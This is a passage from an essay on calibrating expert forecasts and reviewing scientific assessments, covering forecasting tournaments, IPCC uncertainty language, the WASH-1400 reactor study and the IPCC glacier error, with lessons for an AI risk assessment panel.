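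The teams matter most here because their members discussed and criticised each other's forecasts. Members had learned how to criticise constructively and explain their reasoning, and those who commented more tended to be somewhat more accurate. In the first year, other volunteers could see the spread of everyone's forecasts but couldn't discuss them. They did better than people who saw no one else's forecasts but worse than the teams, so seeing other people's forecasts helped, and hearing their reasons helped more. No team had a devil's advocate. Mistaken criticism hurt the score of the critic's own team, so members had a reason to object only when they thought they were likely to be right.

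The largest gain came in the teams of "superforecasters", the top 2% from the first year, but the cause is unclear. Superforecasters were skilled, worked with other skilled people, and had a flattering title. They also made nearly eight forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made fewer than two. Skill was certainly part of the cause. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a study of 743 tournament participants by the same researchers, found that some people were consistently better than others, and that the better forecasters tended to score higher on tests of reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness. A panel could therefore choose some reviewers by their forecasting record, because it is much harder to fake than a reputation for independence.

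A good method can still look bad on a single question. In September 2011 the project's volunteers estimated the chance of a deadly clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters sensibly started near 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams did worse on this question than untrained people working alone, but much better across all the questions.

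### Overconfident officials and underconfident analysts

The tournament's forecasters were slightly overconfident on the whole, but national security officials are far more so, at least when they answer quickly. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries and collected over 60,000 judgments. Most questions were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. About two-thirds would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

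Before the survey, Friedman had a random half of some groups spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better, was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. Almost all the improvement came from expressing less certainty. However, 0.274 is still worse than the 0.25 that a person would get by always answering 50%.

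The officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them a question such as whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and asked others the reverse. The two average probabilities should add up to about 100%, but over 280 questions their sum averaged 110%. On an AI panel, half the members might put the chance of losing control of AI at 15%, while the other half, asked the opposite question, put the chance of keeping control at 95%. The report could then give a risk of 15% or 5%, depending only on the wording. Asking the question both ways takes almost no extra effort, although on a small and divided panel the two halves might also differ by chance.

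Friedman recommends that analysts divide their probability among several explanations instead of judging one at a time. For Iraq's aluminium tubes, the explanations would have been that they were meant for centrifuges, for rockets or for something else. The method resembles analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), but it requires a probability for each explanation, so the analyst can account for how likely each one was before considering the evidence.

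Finished intelligence reports can have the opposite fault, underconfidence. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa, made between 2005 and 2011 by 15 Canadian government analysts who had attached numbers to them in internal drafts. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was an excellent 0.074. But their forecasts were too cautious, and the correction that best fitted the data would have changed a forecast of 75% to about 90%. The analysts were most underconfident about difficult questions and about those that mattered most to policymakers.

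These results somewhat overstate the analysts' accuracy, because Mandel and Barnes had to leave out forecasts that were too vague to score. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, and other forecasts had no number because the analyst had used a word like "might". Counting the forecasts without numbers as 50% raised the Brier score to 0.097, which is still very good. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up on 3,622 more forecasts, again found good calibration and underconfidence. It found no support for the explanation that the analysts had picked easy subjects.

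Unlike Friedman's officials, the Canadian analysts were writing about their own subject, had time to think, and knew that managers and colleagues would question what they wrote. Mandel and Barnes suspect that having to answer to sceptical readers made the analysts cautious. This remains a guess, because they had no comparison group without such readers, but it matters for anyone planning an adversarial review, since criticism that makes overconfident forecasters much better calibrated could make cautious ones much worse. Suppose a forceful critic persuades both groups to lower their probabilities by 15 points. Friedman's officials would say 75% where they had said 90%, and their squared calibration gap would fall from 0.33² ≈ 0.11 to 0.18² ≈ 0.03. The Canadians would say 60% where they had said 75% about events that happened roughly 90% of the time, and their gap would rise from 0.15² ≈ 0.02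 to 0.30² = 0.09.

People who write AI assessments work more like the Canadian analysts, since they write slowly, on their own subject, for critical readers. They may therefore already hedge too much, and reviewers who only ask "are you sure?" would encourage them to hedge more. Finding out whether they hedge too much would require scoring a set of their past forecasts.

### From short questions to expert panels

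Many participants in these studies were managers, officials or working analysts, so the common criticism that psychologists only test students applies less here. Professional standing does not seem to prevent overconfidence. The officials Friedman surveyed were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys online.

The short time span of the questions is a bigger obstacle. Tournament questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and most of the Canadian forecasts covered a year or less. Forecasters on such questions can often look up how frequently similar events have happened, and they soon learn whether they were right. On questions about the next year or two, members of an AI panel could expect similar benefits from training, teamwork and scoring. For an outcome several decades away, they would have neither a record of similar events nor timely feedback.

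The group experiments have a related limit. In the hiring problem, the members already held all the facts they needed between them, and dissent helped because it made them share what they knew. An AI panel may have some scattered knowledge too. A computer security specialist, for example, may know something about containing AI systems that the economists do not. But much of the evidence about losing control of AI this century does not exist yet, so discussion cannot bring it out. A sincere critic can still find a bad argument, such as Team B's claim that the failure to detect a Soviet submarine-hunting system suggested that one might already be in use.

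## How well do the IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales work?

Reviewers can test an estimate only if its authors state it clearly. Since its 2001 assessment, the IPCC has asked its authors to use defined terms for probability and separate terms for the quality of the evidence. An AI panel could copy these scales, and researchers have already found many of their faults.

### From evidence to a likelihood

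Under the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is most robust when several independent lines of good research give consistent results.

The authors then turn the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. More evidence and more agreement should mean more confidence, but there is no formula, so two teams may choose different levels for the same combination. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should give no confidence level and write only "limited evidence, low agreement".

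They add a likelihood term only if they can support a probability, using statistics, models or a formal survey of experts. For the likelihood of an event, their confidence should also be high or very high. The terms are:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
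| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). They should not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

In its fourth assessment, the IPCC also gave confidence levels numbers, and "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* explains that the 2010 guidance dropped these numbers so that nobody would read confidence as a probability.

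The guidance requires authors to explain in the chapter how they reached each rating. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and they suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion. They recommend stating risks both as a chance of dying and as a chance of surviving, which would also catch the bias Friedman found when he asked officials opposite versions of the same question.

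### Three ratings for one ocean current

The sixth assessment's treatment of the Atlantic overturning circulation illustrates the procedure. This system of currents carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Warming, rain and meltwater make the surface water lighter, so less of it should sink. Theory and climate models agree on this for every emissions scenario. In the 2021 volume on physical science, the authors therefore had high confidence that the circulation would weaken this century, and called this "very likely".

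They had only low confidence in the size of the decline, because the models differ widely on it. An abrupt collapse was even harder to assess, because models rarely produce one before 2100, but many may make the circulation too stable and most leave out meltwater from Greenland. The authors had medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would happen before 2100, but gave no likelihood. They said that one would very likely cause abrupt shifts in regional weather. This follows the 2010 advice to rate causes and effects separately, since scientists may know a lot about an event's effects but little about whether it will happen.

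These ratings show readers which parts of the finding are solid. But an earlier IPCC report had called a collapse this century "very unlikely" with high confidence, meaning a probability of 10% or less. By 2021 the IPCC was less sure and no longer gave that upper limit, so a government couldn't tell whether it now thought the probability was 2% or 20%. Authors who follow the procedure strictly drop the probability when they become less confident in it, which is when readers want to know how much it has changed.

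### Overlapping terms and doubtful probabilities

The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, so everything that is virtually certain is also likely. This differs from ordinary usage, since few people would say that the sun is likely to rise tomorrow. "Unlikely" is also broad. On the imaginary AI panel, one camp puts the probability of permanent loss of control at 20% and the other at 0.1%. Both could sign a sentence calling it "unlikely", because the official definition covers both estimates, but they would still disagree as much as before.

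The overlap is easy to remove. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adapted the IPCC's terms for its own assessments. According to a comparison in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, EFSA's "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins.

A likelihood stated with low or medium confidence is more puzzling. Under the 2010 rules it should be rare, but IPCC reports contain findings such as "very unlikely (medium confidence)". Janzwood (2020) interviewed IPCC authors for *Confident, likely, or both?* and found that they understood such pairs in two ways. The philosopher Nicolas Wüthrich had already identified both in the reports. Some authors treat the scales as interchangeable, using likelihood where they have numbers and confidence where they don't. Others use likelihood to report the result of a particular study or set of models, and confidence to give their own judgment of that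 result.

The choice can change the probability. Imagine that a model gives a 5% chance of some event. The authors think there is a 70% chance that the model is sound, and if it isn't, they would put the event at 30%. Their overall probability is

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 12.5%

Authors who use the likelihood scale to report the model's result would write "very unlikely (medium confidence)". But their own overall probability is above the 10% limit for "very unlikely", so a reader who takes the phrase as their opinion will underestimate the risk.

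Some teams avoid this by weakening the likelihood term. In the fifth assessment, the sea-level team took the range that contained 90% of model results and called it only "likely", because the models might share faults. That seems the better practice. The likelihood then includes the team's doubts about the models, and confidence can indicate how far new evidence might move the estimate, which is the role Friedman and Zeckhauser gave it.

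### What readers think the words mean

In 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility", without defining the phrase. Sherman Kent, a historian who helped to run the office responsible, recalled in his 1964 essay "Words of Estimative Probability" that a State Department official asked him what odds it meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

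No attack came. Kent proposed a set of defined terms, such as "probable" for 75%, give or take 12 points, but some of his colleagues disliked attaching numbers to words and the agencies did not adopt a common standard for decades. Intelligence Community Directive 203, in its 2015 version, divides the scale into bands that meet without overlapping:

| Term in Directive 203 | Probability |
|---|---|
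| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, which IPCC authors often do. "Very unlikely" can mean a probability as high as 20% in the directive, compared with 10% on the IPCC's scale, so an official who reads both kinds of report has to remember which scale each one uses.

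Definitions do not help much if readers ignore them. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed people in 24 countries eight sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each was meant to convey. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable.

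One group of participants had the IPCC's table to consult, and another saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second format brought people's answers closer to the IPCC's definitions and made the terms easier to tell apart. It also brought answers from different languages closer together, which should matter to a United Nations panel whose readers will often see a translation. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news item on the study, reports that 27% of people read the terms as intended without the numbers and 40% did with them.

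Even with the range printed in front of them, most people did not answer within it. Perhaps they were giving their own opinion of the climate, or thought the scientists were exaggerating. Printing the numbers is an easy improvement, but a panel shouldn't expect it to fix the whole problem.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the terms of Directive 203 on 924 people. Adding numbers to the terms helped substantially only when the numbers were in brackets in the text. In that format, 66% of answers matched the directive, compared with 32% when readers saw no numbers. A table that people could click on made little difference, so a glossary at the back of an AI report would probably help little.

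Budescu also wants the IPCC to redefine the terms to match how its readers understand them. He and his colleagues asked Americans what the terms meant to them in daily life, calculated new boundaries from the answers, and tested these on the British and Australian responses. About 40% of the interpretations fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. The official ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were much too narrow for ordinary usage. But if the IPCC moved its boundaries, the label on a finding could change from one report to the next even if its estimated probability had not. The IPCC kept the scales unchanged for its sixth assessment partly to stay consistent with the fifth.

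The severity of an outcome can also affect how people interpret a likelihood term. Mastrandrea and colleagues caution authors about this, and *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* cites research in which people assigned a higher probability to the same expression when it described something severe. If a panel calls a catastrophe "very unlikely", the pull towards 50% and the effect of severity would both lead readers to think it more probable than the panel does. The best available protection against this is to state the probability as a number in the same sentence.

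### What authors do with the scales

In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed experts working on the IPCC's sixth assessment and its special reports. They asked what range of probabilities an expression such as "likely" with "high confidence" stood for, and checked whether the answers fell inside the official range.

| Expression | Answers within the official range |
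|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

These figures make the experts look worse than they are, because the test counted an answer as correct only if the whole range fitted. An expert who thinks medium confidence should widen a range may reasonably extend "likely" down to 60%, and the test would mark that answer wrong. But experts would still be disagreeing about how confidence should affect a likelihood range, which the guidance doesn't settle.

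The survey also found that only 12% of experts followed the guidance to give no confidence level for a finding with the weakest evidence and low agreement. This suggests that many authors would rather write "low confidence" than admit that the scale does not apply.

Physical scientists reported following the guidance more often than the others. Of those who answered, 81% said they used it always or very frequently, compared with about half of the social scientists and engineers. Several experts objected that the scales suit measurements better than theories of human behaviour. "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" one asked. An AI assessment contains a lot of economics and political science, so its authors would soon raise the same objection.

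Janzwood also found practical causes for the inconsistency. Authors were short of time, nobody effectively supervised their use of the terms, and other tasks seemed more important. Meanwhile, use of the terms rose from about four a page in the summaries of the fourth assessment to about eleven in two special reports of 2019. Janzwood also found that authors chose different language in the summaries than in the chapters. Katharine Mach and colleagues had earlier found that statements of low certainty were becoming rarer in the summaries. Part of the reason may be the 2010 guidance, which reserves low confidence for areas of major concern. A severe outcome with thin evidence should qualify, but space is limited and an author must be willing to argue for including it.

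The seventh assessment apparently uses the same guidance. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which organisers prepared for a February workshop without the panel's endorsement, still refers to the 2010 note for confidence statements and mentions that a review of the IPCC's procedures is due. Outside experts had from August to October to comment on the first draft of the physical science volume (IPCC, 2026), so new guidance would now come rather late for that volume. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, proposes tying confidence in findings about climate policy to systematic reviews of the evidence. They think that authors often rely on expert judgment that nobody else could reproduce. Their co-authors include Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 guidance.

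### Have the judgments been calibrated?

None of these studies shows whether the IPCC's probabilities were right. Testing that would mean collecting its likelihood statements about the future and scoring them against what happened, as Mandel and Barnes did with Canadian intelligence forecasts. No one seems to have done this, and few statements could be included, because many describe the past and many others describe the end of this century.

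A few forecasts are far enough along to check roughly. In 2013, IPCC authors judged that the average global temperature for 2016 to 2035 was more likely than not to be more than 1 °C above the 1850 to 1900 level, and very unlikely to be more than 1.5 °C above it. Both forecasts will probably hold. The first ten years averaged roughly 1.25 to 1.3 °C above that level. For the whole period to pass 1.5 °C, the next ten would have to average at least 1.7 °C, which would require much faster warming than the recent quarter of a degree per decade.

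The same authors gave a "likely" range for the period of 0.3 to 0.7 °C above the average for 1986 to 2005. On present trends, the result will be close to 0.7 °C, the top of that range. They had set the range below the raw model output, partly because some models seemed to respond too strongly to greenhouse gases. This adjustment seems to have moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

The overlapping terms would make a larger score hard to interpret. If authors called twenty outcomes "likely" and nineteen (95%) happened, the squared calibration gap would be (0.66 − 0.95)² ≈ 0.084 for a reader who took "likely" to mean 66%, but only 0.014 for one who took the middle of the range, 83%. The authors could reply that they made no error, because 95% lies within their definition. When a term's range extends to 100%, outcomes can show that the term was too strong but never that it was too weak,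 so underconfidence goes undetected.

The evidence on the climate models themselves is better. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007 with observed temperatures. Ten matched, and 14 did after the researchers adjusted for differences between expected and actual influences on the climate, such as emissions. This is a good record for the models' physics, but it is weaker evidence about the IPCC's verbal judgments, because only some of the projections came from IPCC reports and the comparison did not involve the IPCC's likelihood terms.

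Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They thought that norms of restraint and fear of seeming alarmist made scientists prefer the less dramatic estimate. Sea level was one of their main examples. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues had calculated in 2012 that it was rising by 3.2 mm a year, whereas the IPCC's best estimate was 2.0 mm.

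The pattern is less regular than this example suggests. In 1990 the IPCC expected warming of about 0.3 °C per decade if emissions continued unchecked, but the actual rate since then has been nearer 0.2 °C, partly because some emissions grew more slowly. Its 1996 projection of sea level was much more accurate than its later ones. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues found in 2025 that it gave a rise of almost 8 cm over 30 years, compared with an actual rise of about 9 cm. But the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, and other errors offset this. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged some overpredictions and discussed selected cases instead of a complete set of forecasts. Their argument is convincing for ice sheets but not yet for the IPCC as a whole.

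A reviewer would need to know which quantities the authors tend to underestimate, because more caution would make those estimates worse, as it would have for the Canadian analysts.

### The ice that nobody could model

Ice sheets were the hardest problem because the most serious outcome was also the least understood. In its 2001 report, the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 9 to 88 cm by 2100. Soon afterwards, an Antarctic ice shelf broke up within weeks and the glaciers behind it sped up. Glaciers in Greenland sped up too. Models couldn't reproduce this behaviour, and experts disagreed about what it meant for the West Antarctic ice sheet, which rests largely on rock below sea level.

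The fourth assessment (2007) responded by leaving future rapid changes in ice flow out of its sea-level projections. Its ranges for the end of the century ran from 18 to 59 cm. It disclosed the omission and stated that larger values "cannot be excluded", but that too little was understood to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper limit. It also calculated that the top of the ranges would rise by 10 to 20 cm if ice flow increased in step with temperature.

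This was honest, but it still misled people. Scientists had become less sure of the worst case, and the IPCC authors had left part of it out of the top figure. That figure fell from 88 cm to 59 cm, so a planner comparing the two reports could think the danger had shrunk. In a 2012 study, Jessica O'Reilly and colleagues traced the omission largely to the breakdown of the earlier consensus on the West Antarctic ice sheet. The IPCC authors could not agree on a new estimate in time.

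When models fail, one way to get a probability is to ask experts. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues did this in a 2019 study of 22 ice-sheet specialists, giving more weight to those who did better on test questions with known answers. Under high warming, the 90% range of the combined estimates included a total sea-level rise of more than 2 metres by 2100. The 2010 guidance allows such surveys as a basis for likelihood, although they cannot fill the gaps in scientists' understanding of the ice.

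The sixth assessment left the poorly understood processes out of its main projections but estimated their possible effect separately. Under very high emissions, the likely range of sea level rise by 2100 was 63 to 101 cm, with medium confidence. The assessment added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, with low confidence. This might happen if floating ice shelves disintegrate early, warm water melts ice that rests below sea level, tall ice cliffs left standing in the sea collapse under their own weight, and Greenland melts faster than expected.

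A storyline is much more useful than "larger values cannot be excluded". Engineers can test a flood barrier design against 2 metres of sea-level rise, and scientists can test each step of the story. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues could simulate the cliff collapse at Thwaites Glacier, one of the most worrying places, because somebody had specified the mechanism. They found that the glacier was less vulnerable this century than some had feared, so the worst case may be less likely than it looked in 2021.

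The IPCC's name for such cases, "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", is less helpful. Its glossary defines these as outcomes whose probability is "low or not well known". The IPCC should not label a probability low when nobody knows it, because that invites readers to mistake low confidence for low likelihood.

### What an AI panel could use

If an AI panel followed the 2010 guidance strictly, it would probably rate the evidence on permanent loss of control as limited and the agreement as low. It would then give neither a confidence level nor a likelihood. The resulting sentence would be clearer than "opinion varies greatly", because it would distinguish limited evidence from disagreement among experts. But a government still could not learn from it whether the experts' estimates range from 1% to 2% or from 0.1% to 20%.

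The scale also lacks detail at low probabilities, where an AI panel would most need it. Its lowest term covers every probability from 0 to 1%, so any panel that adopts the terms would need to use numbers for risks below 1%.

Rating causes and effects separately would transfer well to AI risk. The Safety Report already divides loss of control into capability, propensity and deployment. Evidence about what present systems can do is much better than evidence about what future systems will be inclined to do, and a single rating for the whole outcome hides this difference. The panel could state high confidence in one link and low confidence in another, as the IPCC did for the Atlantic circulation. It could also borrow the practice of writing private estimates before discussion, and print the numbers beside the likelihood terms, and none of these changes would require better data.

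Other parts of the IPCC's method depend on advantages that AI researchers lack. Climate scientists have temperature records going back to the nineteenth century, ice cores that go back much further, and models built on well-tested physics. When they extrapolate to 2100, they can rely on water and ice still obeying the same laws. AI researchers have a few years of tests on systems that companies keep replacing, and no comparable theory of how training produces a system's goals. Ten studies that tested similar models in similar ways could agree and still count as one line of evidence, so an AI panel should be slower than the IPCC to call its evidence robust.

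Unlike ice sheets, companies and governments can react to forecasts, so a warning about AI that leads them to act may reduce the risk it describes. Assessments should therefore state the policies that each likelihood assumes, as the IPCC does when it ties its sea-level ranges to emissions scenarios.

A confidence rating on AI can also go out of date within months. If a panel has high confidence that current systems cannot evade shutdown, the rating applies to the systems researchers tested, and the next release may invalidate it before the report is printed. The authors should list those systems and the test dates next to the rating, so that a reader a year later can tell whether it covers the models then in use.

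## What happened when outsiders challenged a scientific assessment?

Outsiders have also challenged scientific assessments, which are more like an AI panel's reports than secret intelligence estimates are. In 1978 a mixed panel re-examined an American study of nuclear accidents. In 2010 the world's science academies reviewed the IPCC after it made an embarrassing mistake about glaciers. In 2025 five critics of mainstream climate science wrote a report for the US Department of Energy.

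### A probability for a meltdown

In the early 1970s, no American commercial reactor had melted down, so nobody could measure how often meltdowns happen. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen to direct a study of the risk. Saul Levine, a commission official, ran it day to day. The study took sixty people three years.

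Rasmussen's team used event trees and fault trees to break accidents into steps. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree works backwards from a failed system to the pumps, valves and human errors that could have caused it. The team gave each step a probability, combined the probabilities along each path, and added up the results for all the paths that ended in a melted core.

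The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, estimated about one core melt per 20,000 years of operating a reactor, give or take a factor of five. Its executive summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with other risks and put an accident that killed 1,000 people at about the same likelihood as a meteor strike that killed 1,000. The comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident and left out later deaths from cancer.

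### The Lewis panel

In March 1977 Congressman Morris Udall complained that the summary of the Reactor Safety Study gave a "misleading impression" of certainty (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). He asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the new regulator, to have an independent group rewrite it. The commission offered a technical review instead.

Levine then approached the physicist Harold Lewis to chair the review, and they drafted the charter and the list of members together. Although Levine had run the study under review, they chose some people who had criticised it, some who had praised it and some who had taken no position. The seven members included Frank von Hippel, a well-known critic, and Walter Loewenstein, from the electricity industry's research institute. Under the charter, the members were to assess the study's achievements and limitations, which allowed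 criticism in either direction.

In May 1978 another member, Robert Budnitz, accepted a job as Levine's deputy. Lewis kept him on the panel, arguing that it had to be balanced as a whole and that nobody had expected each member to take a middle position on every issue. The panel met twelve times in just over a year and heard from the regulator's staff, the industry and opponents of nuclear power.

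Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the method but were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the error bands. They could not tell whether the probability was too high or too low, because they found faults in both directions. The team had given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency and had dismissed fires and earthquakes on weak grounds. The panel also criticised a smoothing procedure that had slightly raised the estimated risk, and remarked that people would have protested if the procedure had lowered it.

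One of the worst mistakes concerned control rods, which stop a reactor's chain reaction. The team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would fail together. If each rod fails once in 10,000 attempts and they fail independently, the answer is (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred takes the other rods with it, the answer is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶. These differ by a factor of a million, and the team took their geometric mean:

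√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues thought the first model was absurd and the choice of average was arbitrary. They preferred to give only a range when so little was known. An AI panel that pooled estimates of 0.1% and 20% would face the same choice between a geometric mean of 1.4% and an ordinary average of 10%.

The panel also checked how Rasmussen's team had answered its critics. When reviewers of the draft worried about contaminated groundwater, the team replied that radioactive strontium in a nearby river would stay well below the legal limit. Lewis and colleagues repeated the calculation with the study's own figures and got a level ten times the limit. In an ordinary review, reviewers can raise a good objection and the mistake can still remain if nobody checks the reply.

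Von Hippel disagreed with his colleagues on two points, and the panel printed his objections in footnotes on the same pages as the passages he disputed. He doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone had established. The placement of the footnotes made his dissent harder to miss than the State Department's objection about African uranium.

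### What a wider error band changes

Lewis and colleagues thought an uncertainty factor of five was too small but did not have time to work out a better one. Admitting this was honest, but it left regulators unsure whether to use ten or a thousand. In the MacNeil/Lehrer Report television episode *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

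Widening the band is less neutral than it sounds. Rasmussen's team mostly described its probabilities with log-normal curves, which have a long tail on the high side, and reported the median. The mean of such a curve is

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ measures how wide it is. Suppose the median is 1 in 20,000 and a factor of five either way covers 90% of the possibilities. The mean is then about 1 in 12,000. If the factor is 20 and the median stays where it was, the mean rises to about 1 in 3,800. A government deciding how much to spend on safety should use the mean, for the same reason that Obama could have averaged his advisers' estimates. So reviewers who only widen the uncertainty may still raise the risk that a government should plan for, without claiming that the central estimate is too low.

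### What became of the study

In January 1979 the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent Congress a statement accepting the panel's findings (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's overall accident probability as reliable. It told its staff to send out the study only with the Lewis report attached. But it supported wider use of the method, especially for comparing different kinds of accident. Newspapers mainly reported the rejection. In a reply to one correspondent, the commission had to explain that it had accepted the Lewis report without withdrawing its support for WASH-1400.

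Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of cooling water. Rasmussen's team had not foreseen the exact sequence, but it had found that small leaks mattered more than regulators assumed. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was neglecting this result. The method soon came back into favour. The commission published a draft of a successor study in 1987 and substantially changed both the analysis and the text after reviewers commented. According to Bartel, the final 1990 version found plants safer than the 1975 study had.

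The panel was right not to guess whether Rasmussen's number was too high or too low, because half a century later it is still hard to tell. Some people thought the panel should have picked a direction. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* agreed that the study's error bars were too narrow, but put its mean at 12 times too high. The operating record since then provides a rough test. American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years in total, with one core melt. The probability of exactly one melt is about 19% at the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and about 36% at 1 in 4,000, the top of its range. At a twelfth of the study's rate it is 2%, so the correction was probably much too large. But the record favours 1 in 4,000 over 1 in 20,000 by less than 2 to 1, and reactors changed a good deal after 1979.

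### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The IPCC has a permanent review system. Experts and governments comment on drafts, and each chapter's review editors check that the authors have properly considered the comments and advise them on disputes. The authors make the final decisions. After publication, the IPCC releases the drafts, comments and replies, so outsiders can see how the authors handled an objection, which they can't do with the International AI Safety Report.

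The comments on the 2007 assessment show how a false claim got through. The chapter on Asia rated the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. This was physically implausible. A glacier 100 metres thick that thins by half a metre a year lasts for 200 years, and many Himalayan glaciers are thicker than that. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. Graham Cogley and colleagues, who traced the error in 2010, also found a 1996 study that gave 2350 for a similar loss of ice, so somebody may have mixed up the digits.

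Several reviewers came close to catching the IPCC's mistaken claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Japan's government asked how certain the claim was. Another reviewer noticed that the next sentence said the glaciers would only shrink by that date. A third cited research on growing glaciers in the region, and the chapter authors replied that they had been unable to obtain it. The review editors let the passage stand. Most of the IPCC's glacier specialists were working on a different volume, and nobody was assigned to check the 2035 date.

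In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper disputing the alarm about Himalayan glaciers. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chairman, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Two months later the IPCC admitted that its date for the glaciers' disappearance, 2035, was poorly substantiated.

### The 2010 review of the IPCC

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The economist Harold Shapiro chaired a committee of twelve. PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) explained that the committee did not evaluate the panel's scientific conclusions.

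The InterAcademy Council's *Climate Change Assessments, Review of the Processes & Procedures of the IPCC* (2010) found the process successful overall but recommended that review editors use their authority more fully to ensure that authors addressed the main objections and reflected genuine controversies. It recommended that editors summarise the most important comments for the authors, who had been answering trivial and serious ones alike. It also recommended creating an executive committee to run the IPCC between meetings and labelling more clearly any sources that had not been peer reviewed.

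The committee's sharpest criticism was that some authors had expressed high confidence in claims with little evidence, and that some did so by making the claims too vague to refute. It recommended rules for stating and explaining probabilities much like those in the IPCC's 2010 guidance. By November, according to the InterAcademy Council's *2010 Annual Report of the IAC Executive Director* (2010), Pachauri had reported that the IPCC was acting on the advice about uncertainty, transparency and unreviewed sources.

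Because the committee did not examine the estimates, it could not say whether they leaned in one direction. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency did examine the regional impacts in the 2007 report, at the Dutch government's request, and found no errors that undermined the main conclusions. But it noticed that the summaries focused on the most important harms and included little about benefits. There is a case for this focus, since governments need to prepare for harms, but a reader could mistake a list of harms for a balanced forecast.

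Better procedures probably made a similar error less likely, though nobody has measured whether the IPCC's later probabilities were more accurate. A much smaller reform might have caught the 2035 date. If one glaciologist had been assigned to check the boldest claims about ice and allowed to demand their sources, that person could have found the mistake in an afternoon.

### Red teams for climate science

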